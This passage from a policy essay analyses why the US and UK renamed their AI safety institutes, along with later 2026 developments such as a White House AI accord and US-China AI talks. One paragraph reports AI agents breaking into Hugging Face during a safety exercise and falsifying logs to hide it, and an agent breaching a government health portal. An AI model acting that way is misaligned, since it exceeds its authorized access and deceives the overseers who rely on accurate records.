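Fortune (2025) suggested that the threat of cuts at the American institute that February might be due to a general shift towards putting innovation first and to Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies. But it pointed out that cuts would not fit well with Lutnick's position, since he had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier.

A change of government explains the American decision fairly well, since Joe Biden's administration had created the institute. It explains the British decision less well, because Labour had already been in power for seven months and had kept the old name until then. The timing suggests that Kyle wanted to please Washington, but he could also have chosen to announce the change in Munich because he was at a security conference there.

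Dislike of regulation would explain much of Lutnick's language. If so, an institute with a narrow remit would also have been at risk, because a government that wants companies to move faster has as much reason to resist a test for bioweapons as a test for bias. Carvao (2025), writing in July, thought the United States was turning away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. On that account, people who worried about catastrophe and people who worried about rights both lost the argument.

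Competition with China is clearly part of the explanation too. Lutnick asked his center to assess "adversary" AI systems and check them for backdoors, and Kyle wanted the democratic world to maintain its leadership. But competition explains why both governments added new tasks better than why either dropped old ones, since a rival's chatbot can be biased as well as insecure.

The evidence on industry pressure is ambiguous. Britain announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic on the same day it announced the new name, and the American center became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. These facts show that officials wanted good relations with companies, but they don't show that companies asked for the changes. MacKenzie counted industry groups among the institute's supporters, so their influence may have helped keep it open.

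Early drafts of the two announcements, or messages between ministers and their advisers, could help to separate these explanations. They could show whether anyone had complained about bias before the decision or only added the point when explaining it afterwards. Researchers could also compare countries whose institutes had similar remits but whose governments had different attitudes to regulation. Breadth would look like the cause if the broad institutes lost their names or budgets everywhere, but not if this happened only under governments hostile to regulation.

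Britain and the United States offer a crude comparison. Alondra Nelson had described the British institute as an attempt to narrow safety and the American approach as broad, yet both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. If her description is right, a narrower remit did not keep the word in the British institute's name. The comparison is weaker because the British institute also listed bias among its concerns.

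The dates also suggest that diplomats deserve little of the blame. Albergotti's source worried about "woke AI" in early March 2024, about two weeks before the General Assembly adopted its broad definition. The same article mentions Google's Gemini model, which had recently shown America's founding fathers as black, and says advocates feared such incidents hurt the whole safety movement. Those pictures were probably far better known to voters than the second paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration.

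None of this shows that breadth caused the name changes. Breadth probably made safety easier to attack, because it gave hostile officials particular words to delete and a grievance their supporters already shared. But an administration whose vice-president dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" would most likely have turned against an institute with a narrow focus too.

### What came back in 2026

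The Trump administration had been avoiding the subject of AI safety but started to return to it in June 2026, which suggests that breadth had not ruined the subject's reputation. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the models' cybersecurity risks.

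The following month, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Loss of control had been mostly a prediction when Lutnick limited his center to "demonstrable" risks, but now it had real victims. The Australian case may also concern rights, because an agent that reads someone's medical records violates their privacy regardless of intent.

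Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The quoted passages mention neither human rights nor the SDGs, though "benefits" could include development.

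China and the US evidently agreed to talk about AI while wanting to discuss different things. Guo Jiakun, who speaks for China's foreign ministry, said the talks could help bring about "AI for good and for all", the same phrase governments had used at Bletchley, and called for a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, mentioned narrower concerns about AI agents that people can't control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

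The agreement doesn't yet require much of either side. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the summit, notes that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Another analyst, Kyle Chan, gave the example of an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital.

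Under a threshold like that, the welfare claimant's case would never be reported through the channel, however many people a benefits program wrongly accused. This seems right for an emergency line between two rival powers, since China's government doesn't need to know by the next morning that a welfare office in Ohio has treated claimants unfairly.

The first talks were due by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue. He expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. It is unclear from his quoted remarks whether the delegations had met.

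The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of six technology companies on 29 September, has more definite follow-up. It is one page long and voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes four layers of controls and audits, starting with internal monitoring of models in areas "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and measures to stop models from hacking or accessing systems without authorization. The words "such as" would allow a company to monitor for discrimination too, but the accord doesn't seem to call for that.

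Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
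- By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord.

None of these deadlines had passed by the time of the meeting, so compliance could not yet be judged. The companies had agreed to be checked mainly by people they would choose themselves, and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". Still, observers will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

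According to the White House, the auditors' task is to monitor "model safety". The administration was using the word again, in a fairly narrow sense, 18 months after removing it from the name of its own institute, so any damage the word had suffered in Washington wasn't permanent.

The administration also changes names for reasons that have nothing to do with breadth. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters and other non-statutory documents. The White House said the new phrase better captured the technology's promise, and Trump had posted online that he disliked the word "AI". The administration may therefore not have needed a strong reason to rename the institute.

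Supporters of a narrow meaning can fairly point out that everything on Bessent's list and in the named parts of the accord is narrow. They also have good reason to leave out the SDGs when dealing with this government. But the agents' break-ins changed the politics at the same time, and there is no sign that anyone offered Trump a broader text and he refused it. The events of autumn 2026 are therefore better evidence that a narrow agenda can succeed with a hostile government than that a broad one had been preventing agreement.

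### What the public expects

In his letter to the committee, Kyle wrote that the change of focus "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. His argument is also slightly circular, because people's expectations of an organisation depend partly on its name. Someone who hears of a "security institute" will probably think of spies and hackers, and will not expect it to examine biased benefits programs.

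Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so the public probably doesn't want officials to ignore immediate harms. But we can't infer from this whether people would call those harms a matter of safety, or which body they would want to deal with them.

A survey could test Kyle's claim. Researchers could ask half of a representative sample about an "AI Safety Institute" and the other half about an "AI Security Institute". Everyone would choose which of three problems the institute should work on: a model that helps someone make a pathogen, a program that wrongly stops benefits for people from one ethnic group, and a crop-disease app that works only in English. They could choose as many as they liked.

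Suppose 60% of the first group and 20% of the second chose the benefits program. The old name would have led many people to expect work on discrimination, and Kyle could say he had stopped the institute from promising something it didn't do. If 60% of both groups chose it, most people would expect that work under either name, and he would have moved the institute further from public expectations. Researchers could then tell all the respondents that the institute does not focus on bias, and ask whether they trust it more or less.
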